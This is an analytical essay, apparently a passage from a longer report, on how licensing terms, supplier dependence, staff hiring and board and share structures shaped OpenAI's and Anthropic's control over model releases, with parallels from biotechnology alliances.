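The deal OpenAI and Microsoft made in October 2025 supports this doubt. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit company, and according to Field, the companies struck the deal while OpenAI was seeking that approval. Microsoft got rights to the models that the clause had been written to keep from it. OpenAI gave up the right to withhold these models years before it expected to need it, so it never reached the point of having to choose between its mission and its computers when AGI arrived.

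The clause may still have been useful to OpenAI. Microsoft could not be certain that OpenAI would never invoke it, so Microsoft had a reason to make concessions in exchange for changing it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and let OpenAI publish some open-weight models. In April 2026 it gave up its exclusive licence. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of this OpenAI obtained in return for weakening the AGI clause, but it probably obtained at least some of it that way.

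That is a good defence of the clause as a bargaining tool but a poor one of it as a safety measure, because OpenAI could only trade the clause for other things by giving up some of its power to hold back AGI.

### A fixed end date instead

The obvious advantage of ending Microsoft's licence on a fixed date, now the end of 2032, is that everyone knows in advance when it will end. A bank that builds its fraud checks on Microsoft's copy of a model no longer has to worry that an announcement about AGI will complicate its access to the model. The fixed date also removes one possible cause of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Microsoft.

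A date may also make the companies more honest. Under the old clause, OpenAI had a financial reason to exaggerate what its systems could do, and Microsoft had a reason to play it down. OpenAI can now describe a powerful new model frankly without anyone suspecting it of trying to escape a contract. In Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, the journalist Alex Heath took the April agreement as confirmation that declaring AGI no longer matters, which seems right for the two companies' finances.

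The main objection to a date is that it ignores what the technology can do. If OpenAI builds AGI at the start of 2028, Microsoft will have rights to it for five years. OpenAI may most need to hold a model back during those years, while it is still learning how the system behaves and whether its safeguards work. OpenAI also doesn't have to tell anyone that it has reached AGI. The panel, though far from ideal, would have given people outside the two companies a formal role in judging whether it had.

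Replacing a milestone with a date can help a lab if progress is slow, because the licensee's rights end even if AGI never comes. OpenAI probably did not gain much from this. When the companies announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights were "extended through 2032", they implied that the rights already had an earlier end date. OpenAI therefore already had two possible ways out of the licence, a date and AGI. It gave up the AGI exit, which mattered more for safety, and accepted a later date.

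The exchange still makes sense for a lab that mainly wants to sell its models more widely, since OpenAI got its non-exclusive licence in April 2026 without having to convince anybody that it had built AGI. But the serious loss for a lab that wants to be able to keep a dangerous system to itself came six months earlier, when OpenAI let Microsoft's rights continue past AGI. After that, the clause no longer required Microsoft to stop using a model, so removing it in April did little to reduce OpenAI's power to hold one back.

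## When the lab depends on the licensee for money, computing power, staff and customers

The AGI clause may not have been the only right that OpenAI could not use without doing itself too much harm. A contract can leave every release decision to the lab while the licensee supplies the lab's money and computing power, sells its models and is ready to hire its staff. If the lab's managers expect to lose that support by releasing a model, they may decide against the release without anyone breaking the contract.

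### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) tries to explain why people who have the right to decide often don't control what happens. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. Neither knows which projects are good, but each can spend effort finding out. If the superior has found out, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, without the formal authority to make it.

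Suppose an AI lab's board studies 20% of proposed launches closely enough to form its own view, and its chief executive studies 90% that closely. The board decides the 20% it has studied. The chief executive decides 90% of the rest, which is 72% of all launches (0.8 × 0.9), even though the board could overrule any of those decisions. Neither knows enough about the remaining 8%, so the lab doesn't launch them.

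OpenAI's board was in much the same position when the company launched ChatGPT. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch from social media, according to testimony reported by GeekWire, so they could not have stopped it beforehand. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman described the launch as a research preview that used existing technology, and said the board had been talking about a chat product for months.

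A licensee can also gain influence by being well informed. Nadella acknowledged in court that Microsoft's right to place its own engineers inside OpenAI eventually meant that one in ten engineers there would be a Microsoft employee (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Piedmont Exedra describes this ratio as a future entitlement. Engineers who work alongside OpenAI's staff will probably hear of a planned release early enough for Microsoft to object.

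In November 2023, OpenAI's directors knew enough to dismiss Altman, and they used their formal authority to do it. Five days later they took him back because OpenAI depended on people who were threatening to leave, not because the board lacked information.

### The hold-up problem

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives a reason why dependence matters even between companies that keep their contracts. No contract covers everything, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. For example, a lab may have a contract for 50,000 processors and find that a popular new model needs 80,000. The owner of the data centre decides whether to supply the other 30,000, and at what price.

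Hart (2017) calls this the hold-up problem in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, and illustrates it with a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract requires coal but does not specify its ash content. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, which costs more to produce. The mine's owner can demand a high price because coal from elsewhere would be expensive to bring in. The plant's owner could have avoided the problem by buying the mine, or by building at an equal distance from several mines and paying more for transport.

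OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft for computing power by running its services on Azure and training its models on supercomputers that Microsoft had built for it. It could not buy Microsoft, so its only realistic protection was to find more suppliers.

Microsoft had also made itself dependent on OpenAI continuing to produce good models. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. Microsoft also took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams.

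### A worked example

Suppose a lab wants to publish a model's weights and its contract allows this, but its main investor objects. The lab expects to gain $200 million from the release. The investor also supplies extra computing capacity that it has never promised to provide, and losing that capacity would cost the lab $800 million. If the lab expects the investor to withhold it in response, the lab doesn't publish, because publishing would leave it $600 million worse off.

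Now suppose a second supplier could replace 80% of the lost capacity. The lab would lose only the remaining 20%, which is worth 1.6.

| | One supplier | A second supplier replaces 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | 2 | 2 |
| Loss if the investor withholds capacity | 8 | 1.6 |
| Net result | −6 | +0.4 |
| The lab's choice | Gives way | Publishes |

The contract is the same in both cases, but the lab's decision changes because it has another supplier. The lab must be able to replace more than 75% of the capacity, because at exactly 75% the loss equals the gain. It doesn't have to use the second supplier, but it must be able to switch quickly. A supplier that needs a year to adapt the model to its own chips is little help to a lab whose customers need service this week.

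The second supplier must also be willing to help. If both suppliers sell the lab's models, both may object to the lab giving away its model weights, and the lab could still lose all 8.

Grossman and Hart's theory suggests an objection to this example. They assume that companies can renegotiate easily once they know what is at stake, and will then agree on whatever is best for them jointly. Suppose the release would cost the investor 5, which is more than the lab would gain. The companies are then jointly better off if the lab doesn't publish, whichever of them is stronger. A lab with other suppliers could demand at least 2 for keeping the weights private, while a lab without them might get nothing. On this view, dependence changes how much money the lab receives but not what it releases.

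That is a good argument about two companies that care only about money. It is weaker if the lab wants to publish for the sake of its mission, since a payment may not make up for not publishing. The agreement that suits the two companies also ignores everyone outside the negotiation, such as a university that would have used the weights.

### Would the investor carry out the threat?

Suppose withholding the capacity would cost the investor 1, because the lab's products would then earn the investor less. Before the release, the investor has good reason to threaten to withhold it. Once the weights are public, the investor cannot get them back, and carrying out the threat would only lose it another 1. An investor that cared only about this release would therefore leave the capacity in place, and a lab that understood this would publish and keep its gain of 2.

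But most investors do care about later releases. If an investor can accept a loss of 1 now to deter the lab from another release that would do it 5 in harm, the punishment is worth it. The investor may also lose nothing by withholding computing capacity. Nadella said Microsoft's AI teams were short of computing power because so much of it went to OpenAI, so Microsoft had a good use for any machines it took back.

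With one supplier, the lab gives way if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the investor would punish it, since a 25% chance of losing 8 is an expected loss of 2. With the second supplier, it publishes even if punishment is certain.

Drug companies face a similar choice when they pay for research at smaller firms. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) studied 580 biotechnology agreements, some of which let the funder end the project and take broad rights to the results. They argue that the threat of termination stops researchers from spending the money on other projects, while the cost of termination stops the funder from ending a project merely to gain an advantage. So a threat that is expensive to carry out can still be useful, but mainly when the other side has given real cause for it.

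A licensee often doesn't need to threaten a lab to influence its decisions. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire, Altman had told employees that Microsoft's Nadella and Kevin Scott said OpenAI must reach it to justify the next investment. When Nadella asked in January 2023 about a paid version of ChatGPT, Altman asked whether he had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella replied that sooner was best, and OpenAI launched the subscription on 1 February.

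OpenAI had its own reasons to charge, because it had run out of capacity and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Nadella's answer may not have changed the launch date. Still, Altman asked his largest investor when to launch a product, even though no known contract required him to.

### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the directors did not consult it. Murati, by then the chief technology officer, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

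By the next evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team, and matching their pay and the shares they had yet to receive, would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft later extended the offer to everyone at OpenAI, and hundreds of employees said they would go. On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board.

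Luciano-Adams reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. Toner said the offer made the employees' threats to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The employees had the same problem as the investor in the worked example, because those who resigned in protest could lose a fortune in shares. Microsoft's offer removed much of that cost, so the directors had to take the threat seriously.

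Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then voted to reinstate him. He told the court he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of vote "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra.

The offer was only one reason the board gave way. Greg Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Even without the offer, OpenAI could well have lost many of its best people to Google or a new company. Toner claimed that Microsoft made the threat of resignations more credible, which is easier to believe than Musk's claim that Microsoft helped to engineer a coup.

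Nadella's explanation is also plausible. He testified that he wanted to help the board get control of its own employees, and that a mass departure would have hurt both companies. Waters adds that Nadella worried Altman's team might join Google or start a competitor. Nadella had reason to offer OpenAI's staff jobs even if he didn't want the board to fail, because the offer protected Microsoft whether they stayed or left. But it also made it much harder for the directors to stand by their decision.

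### Choosing the new directors

The board made the final decision on OpenAI's releases, so a change of directors could affect every later release. On 21 November Altman discussed board candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire published details from a version of the messages that came out at the trial with the names restored. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because, he told the court, both had ties to Microsoft's competitors.

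Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep the company from collapsing.

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, was too unpredictable and risky. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it, and Summers got the board seat.

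Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, said that the outgoing board had technically appointed its successors. Both statements are probably accurate, but they concern formal authority. The outgoing directors could have insisted on Greene, but their largest investor had rejected her and most of their staff had another job offer. The texts don't show that the two rejected candidates would otherwise have been appointed, so it's hard to say how much Microsoft's objections changed the result.

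In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) judged the settlement very favourable to the company. Microsoft also pressed for an observer's seat on OpenAI's new board and got one. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer needed the seat (Axios, *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, 2024).

### "Below them, above them, around them"

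Shortly after the dismissal, Nadella told *New York* magazine that Microsoft would be fine if OpenAI disappeared the next day. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he said, and added, "We are below them, above them, around them." Musk's lawyers asked him about the remark in May 2026. According to The American Bazaar, he answered that he had been trying to tell customers as clearly as possible that they could count on Microsoft and that Copilot, its AI assistant, would keep working whatever happened at OpenAI.

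The remark was at least partly true, as it had to be to reassure customers. Microsoft had OpenAI's existing models and the machines to run them, so a bank using Copilot would have noticed no change if OpenAI had closed that weekend.

"All the capability" was an exaggeration. Microsoft would hardly have considered spending $25 billion on OpenAI's staff if it could have built the next model without them. Nadella testified that Microsoft had handed much of the core development work to OpenAI and now had "a massive dependency" on it, GeekWire reports. In April 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small supplier, for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft grew into the more powerful company.

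Nadella had reason to stress Microsoft's strength when he addressed customers in 2023 and its risks when he addressed a jury in 2026. Together, his statements suggest that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI only for a while. Its licence protected its existing products, but it still needed OpenAI's researchers to make better ones.

### The reported right to end the deal

Microsoft reportedly also had a right, dating from 2019, to end the deal if OpenAI replaced its chief executive. This is unconfirmed, and GeekWire's account of the court documents doesn't mention such a right, though it covers Microsoft's approval rights and the events of November 2023 in detail.

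If the right existed, it would have given the directors another reason to hesitate before dismissing Altman. But using it to end the deal could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models. Offering to hire the staff was a much better response, because Microsoft would keep its rights to the existing models and gain the people who knew how to build new ones. It also needed no special clause to make the offer.

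### How much each company depends on the other

OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. GeekWire puts its 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion, up from $2 billion in 2023. By that figure, the commitment is about twelve times OpenAI's revenue for 2025, and OpenAI can pay only if it keeps growing quickly or raises more money.

Microsoft also benefits greatly from the relationship. According to trial testimony reported by Quartz (2026), it had received roughly $9.5 billion in total revenue through OpenAI, less than the $13 billion it had invested. Most of the expected return is still to come. OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion in October 2025.

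| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | About $13 billion | Quartz |
| Microsoft's revenue through OpenAI so far | About $9.5 billion | Quartz |
| Value of Microsoft's stake, October 2025 | About $135 billion | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's additional Azure commitment | $250 billion | GeekWire |
| Reported limit on OpenAI's revenue-share payments | $38 billion | GeekWire |

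OpenAI's $250 billion commitment gives Microsoft power over OpenAI, but it also gives Microsoft a strong interest in keeping OpenAI in business. If Microsoft builds data centres for OpenAI and OpenAI cannot pay, Microsoft has to find other customers for them. The commitment can also protect OpenAI from hold-up, provided that Microsoft has promised to supply the capacity as firmly as OpenAI has promised to buy it.

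The revenue share gives Microsoft another reason not to damage OpenAI. At a rate of 20%, Microsoft would receive the full $38 billion only after OpenAI had earned $190 billion in revenue. If Microsoft withheld computing power and OpenAI lost customers, Microsoft would receive smaller payments and its stake in OpenAI would be worth less.

OpenAI depends much less on Microsoft for computing power than it once did. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026, "Three years ago, we relied on a single compute provider." By then OpenAI had several. It had found a replacement for some of the capacity that Microsoft could withhold, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it had reached the equivalent of the 75% in the worked example.

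### Anthropic's several suppliers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has spread its dependence over more companies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) cites the company's stock-market prospectus, which shows that it has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing. Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft account for at least $389.9 billion of that. Chip leases could bring the total to $750 billion.

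If one of the four suppliers objected to a release, Anthropic could turn to the other three, like the power plant in Hart's example that sits between several mines. A supplier that refused to sell Anthropic extra capacity would also be sending a very large customer to its competitors.

Having several suppliers doesn't reduce the total Anthropic owes, however. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, so even the lower commitment is almost 15 times a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic owes much of the money even if its customers use its models very little, and many of those customers can leave at short notice. In June 2026, it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Anthropic warns in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

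This kind of dependence pushes a lab towards releasing models. Suppose Anthropic's testers want to hold back a new model for six months while they study a dangerous ability. No supplier has to approve the delay, and perhaps none would object. But Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power during those six months, and customers might move to a competitor with a newer model. Withholding a model can therefore be very expensive even for a lab that is free from pressure by any single investor.

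### Evidence from biotechnology

Economists have studied this question more thoroughly in drug research, where small biotechnology firms often give large companies rights to their discoveries in exchange for money. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) examined which side got control. According to *The Business of Biotechnology*, the study covered 200 alliances and counted up to 25 control rights in each. These included the rights to manufacture the drug, market it or shelve the project.

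The firms with more money kept more of the rights, even after Lerner and Merges allowed for the year each firm signed. They found no similarly clear relationship between the rights a firm kept and how far its research had advanced. Having enough money to wait for a better offer therefore seems to protect a firm more than having something valuable to sell.

*Supplemental Materials for "The Control of Technology Alliances"* (1998) describes the extremes. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs to the body, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it and in return got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80% of the votes and the power to block alliances with anyone else. Ciba-Geigy could also license and manufacture every product ALZA had or later developed.

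The managers of ImmuLogic, which worked on allergy drugs, feared that a large partner would drag out negotiations until the firm had almost run out of money. They therefore sold shares to the public in May 1991 and signed an alliance only in December. ImmuLogic kept many control rights, including an equal say in planning how to sell its drugs in the United States.

Contractual control does not always work in practice, as ALZA's later history shows. Ciba-Geigy had almost complete formal authority over ALZA, but ALZA's researchers worked around its managers or ignored their instructions. In 1981 the Swiss company gave up and agreed to sell back its shares.

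A firm can also keep control by accepting worse financial terms. In its 1992 alliance with the drug company Eli Lilly, Repligen accepted a lower royalty, 5% of the sales price, in exchange for the right to manufacture the drug itself and sell it to Lilly for more than it expected to spend on making it. Three years later Lilly cancelled the project because its priorities had changed, and Repligen's rights did not allow it to prevent the cancellation.

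Bad management, rather than lack of money, might explain why poor firms lose control, since a sensible partner would insist on supervising a badly run firm. Ciba-Geigy probably doubted ALZA's managers. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, partly separate the two explanations by comparing 200 agreements from 1980 to 1995 according to how easily the whole industry could raise money at the time. The comparison helps because a slump in the stock market can leave well-run firms short of money too.

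Firms that signed when money was scarce were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner, and their alliances were significantly less successful. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), an earlier version of the study, linked the poor results specifically to agreements from those periods that gave the larger partner most of the control. When markets recovered, the companies were unusually likely to renegotiate.

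So a firm that is short of money can end up with a contract that serves both sides badly, because it can't afford to wait for better terms and gives the larger partner control even where it would have used that control better itself. The parallel with AI is imperfect. A drug firm usually sells one or two products to a partner that knows far more about marketing them, whereas OpenAI built a consumer product more popular than anything comparable from Microsoft. But drug firms and AI labs both depend on outside money for years before they know how valuable their work will be.

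### What OpenAI recovered as its backers multiplied

OpenAI's history broadly fits the biotechnology findings. In early 2021, when it relied on Microsoft for nearly everything, it was ready to concede a lot. By April 2026 it had large investments from other companies and large computing contracts with them, and it persuaded Microsoft to give up its exclusive licence.

The October 2025 agreement shows that new backers don't always help straight away. OpenAI wanted to raise money from a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The investment depended on OpenAI restructuring its for-profit company by the end of the year, which required Microsoft's approval. Microsoft therefore had the power to stop the deal, even though it had no board seat and "zero voting rights" at the time, according to a GeekWire report citing Microsoft executive Michael Wetter.

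SoftBank's deadline initially strengthened Microsoft's position in this hold-up problem, because each month of delay brought OpenAI closer to losing SoftBank's money. The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. Presumably, a higher value meant a smaller share for Microsoft's earlier investments. The two sides settled on a 32.5% share for Microsoft, which fell to 27% after other investors put in their money.

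In return for its restructuring, OpenAI made the huge Azure commitment and extended Microsoft's rights to its models. The deal also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Six days after it closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI therefore had a much better alternative to Azure than before when it negotiated with Microsoft again six months later, this time over the right to sell its models through Amazon.

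The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI gained control because it became less dependent. Microsoft may have been willing to give up exclusivity anyway, since in return it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its resale revenue. OpenAI's rapidly rising sales would have strengthened its bargaining position even without Amazon. The biotechnology studies add evidence from hundreds of other agreements that money and control tend to move together.

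### When the licensee hires the staff

A lab can keep every right discussed so far but lose the people it needs to use them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the AI company Inflection, along with most of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. That August Google hired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, along with some of its researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology.

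Both labs kept a great deal of legal control because their licences were non-exclusive. Microsoft and Google could get what they wanted without buying the labs.

Hart's example of a power plant buying a coal mine helps explain why. The purchase does the plant little good if only the current manager can run the mine, because she can still demand whatever she likes. An AI company whose value lies in a few researchers is like that mine. A rival that hires the researchers and licenses the models gets most of what it would have got by buying the company, and the owners are left with rights they may no longer be able to use.

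How much control a company loses when its staff leave depends on the decision it faces. Publishing the weights of a finished model takes only a few people, so Inflection could still have done that after most of its staff had gone. Running an API takes more people, and training a competitive new model takes a large, skilled team. A company without such a team gains little from being free to release new models.

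OpenAI came close to the same position in November 2023. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and had offered jobs to its staff. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman and the employees had left for Microsoft, the board would still have controlled OpenAI and its right to release GPT-4, but Microsoft would also have had GPT-4 and most of the people who could build its successor.

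## Ownership and boards that limit the investor's influence

In November 2023 Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI and no seat on its board, so it could put pressure on the directors only from outside, by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. An investor with votes or a seat could influence the board's decisions directly. A lab that wants to limit this influence has to decide who may vote and who may attend board meetings, preferably before it accepts the investment.

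### Five ways to influence a lab from inside

| Route | How an investor could use it | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Replace directors who approve an unwelcome release | Non-voting shares, or a special share that lets somebody else choose the directors |
| Board seat | Vote against the release and hear about it early | Appointments by a body that the investor doesn't control |
| Board observer | Hear about the release early and argue against it | No observer, or one who leaves the room when releases come up |
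| Approval right | Refuse consent to something else the lab needs until it changes its plans | A short list of matters that need consent |
| Embedded staff | Learn of the release from daily work | Limits on what those staff may see and pass on |

Shareholders rarely vote on a product launch. In an American company, the directors run the business and the shareholders elect the directors, so shareholders influence a launch mainly through the threat of replacing directors. Suppose a lab with seven directors plans to publish a model's weights, and an investor with 51% of the votes objects. The investor can't stop the release immediately, but it can replace the directors at the next election, and the directors know this when they decide whether to publish.

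An investor's board observer can attend meetings but not vote. However, if the observer hears in March about a launch planned for June, the investor has three months to use whatever other influence it has. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

An investor's approval right can affect a release even if it covers only other decisions, such as fundraising. If a lab needs the investor's consent to raise money by December, the investor can ask the lab to change its launch plans in return.

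### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought all of DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, so it didn't need any special rights there. The founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and later spent years asking for much more. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure of the kind non-profits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team.

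DeepMind was asking its owner to give up control and had little to offer in exchange. It also relied on Google's money, and its 2019 accounts show that its parent company waived a debt of £1.1 billion. The researchers could have threatened to leave, but that evidently wasn't enough to win independence.

Google's ownership did not keep DeepMind from publishing. In July 2021, two months after the *Journal*'s report, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A lab may release a great deal if its owner allows it, but the owner can later withdraw that permission.

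Anthropic secured its protection a few months before Amazon first invested. At the close of a funding round in 2023, it changed its charter to create a special class of stock, which it gave to a trust (as Anthropic explains in its account of the trust). OpenAI had also put a non-profit in charge before Microsoft's first investment, but it reconsidered that arrangement in 2024, when Microsoft was already its largest investor.

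### Microsoft's rights inside OpenAI

From 2019 the non-profit's board governed OpenAI's for-profit company, and Microsoft had no say in choosing its members. Microsoft did have the right to approve certain "major decisions" and to place its own employees inside OpenAI.

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers asked Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive, about the approval right. He replied that all the limited partners (investors who put in money but do not run the company) had major decision rights, according to Lopatto, a journalist who covered the trial live. Lopatto thought this was a poor line of attack because Microsoft had contributed more than 90% of OpenAI's initial investments without getting a majority of the board, which was "less control than Musk wanted for more money".

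Wetter's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because approval depended on how much money each partner had put in, and Microsoft's share in 2019 was 85%. If ten other investors had contributed the remaining 15%, all eleven would have had the same formal right, but Microsoft could have approved or blocked any major decision even if the other ten all disagreed.

Releasing a model was not among the known examples of major decisions that needed Microsoft's approval, which suggests that OpenAI kept control over releases. The approval right still gave Microsoft a strong position in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. It is unclear whether Microsoft kept such rights afterwards.

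Embedded staff could learn a lot, though they could hardly block anything. At the one-in-ten ratio that Piedmont Exedra reported, a company of 3,000 people would also have 300 from Microsoft. They could give Microsoft useful information without spying. For example, an engineer who prepares a new model to run on Azure has to know when it will be ready, and may reasonably tell a manager at Microsoft.

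OpenAI could have limited this by keeping Microsoft's employees out of release planning or forbidding them to report on it. But Microsoft supplied the computers, so it needed to know about large launches anyway to plan its servers.

### How the non-profit kept control of OpenAI

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the non-profit in charge.

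OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, and Microsoft owns 27%. According to California Insider, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that the Foundation's board still controls the company.

Taylor's claim is plausible despite the Foundation's smaller stake, because the Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, known as Class N. Under the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board may appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares, so Microsoft could not appoint any even if it doubled its stake.

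The memorandum and the Delaware statement both describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them. This may just be loose drafting. If other shareholders can also vote directors out, Microsoft might help remove one, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create other new shares that vote on directors. Licences are not listed, but an exclusive licence to all of OpenAI's technology might count as a sale of "material assets", which does need approval. A narrower licence probably would not count, so the company's directors could probably sign another agreement like Microsoft's without the Foundation's formal consent. The Foundation could still replace them for doing so.

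Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Foundation's special shares. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to any charter amendment that would remove its sole right to appoint directors. That is a short time to examine such a change, but the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Both attorneys general have also reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

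The agreement with California could still change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify it. But OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the other side's written consent. This puts it in a stronger position than DeepMind, which could ask only its owner, Google, for independence, because OpenAI has made promises to officials who don't own any of it.

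### The committee that can halt a release

The attorneys general also set conditions that directly affect releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must remain part of the Foundation. The committee can stop the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

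Suppose OpenAI's testers want six more months to study a model that is good at breaking into computers, and the delay would cost $5 billion in sales. Microsoft would lose some of that through its revenue share. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to weigh the shareholders' loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss. Obsolete reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, called this rule and the committee's powers "silver linings".

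The rule is much less useful to OpenAI when it wants to release a model than when it wants to hold one back. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of an old, harmless model for universities to study, Microsoft could object that free copies would reduce sales. The directors could take Microsoft's loss into account because the release wouldn't be a safety question. The committee can halt a release but can't order one.

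Much also depends on whether the Foundation's directors are willing to disagree with the company, since many of them sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals. But in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), she says that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

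The conditions partly address this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, cannot be a director of the company, though he can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors. Delaware also required that, within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Kolter is one, and the other is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

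Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors' dismissal of Altman is weak evidence against Weissman's claim, because they had to take Altman back and an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety.

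Weissman's point is fair about the past, but the committee now has clearer legal powers, and the old board's defeat does not show that these are useless. However, Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's own safety framework, Altman or a person he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. To use its powers, Kolter's committee would therefore have to intervene against the chief executive, probably with customers already waiting for the model.

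### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, about as much as Microsoft owns of OpenAI. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic's computing power, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic's main protection against the two companies is that their shares carry no voting rights.

Anthropic described the arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Each class of shares has different rights.

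| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
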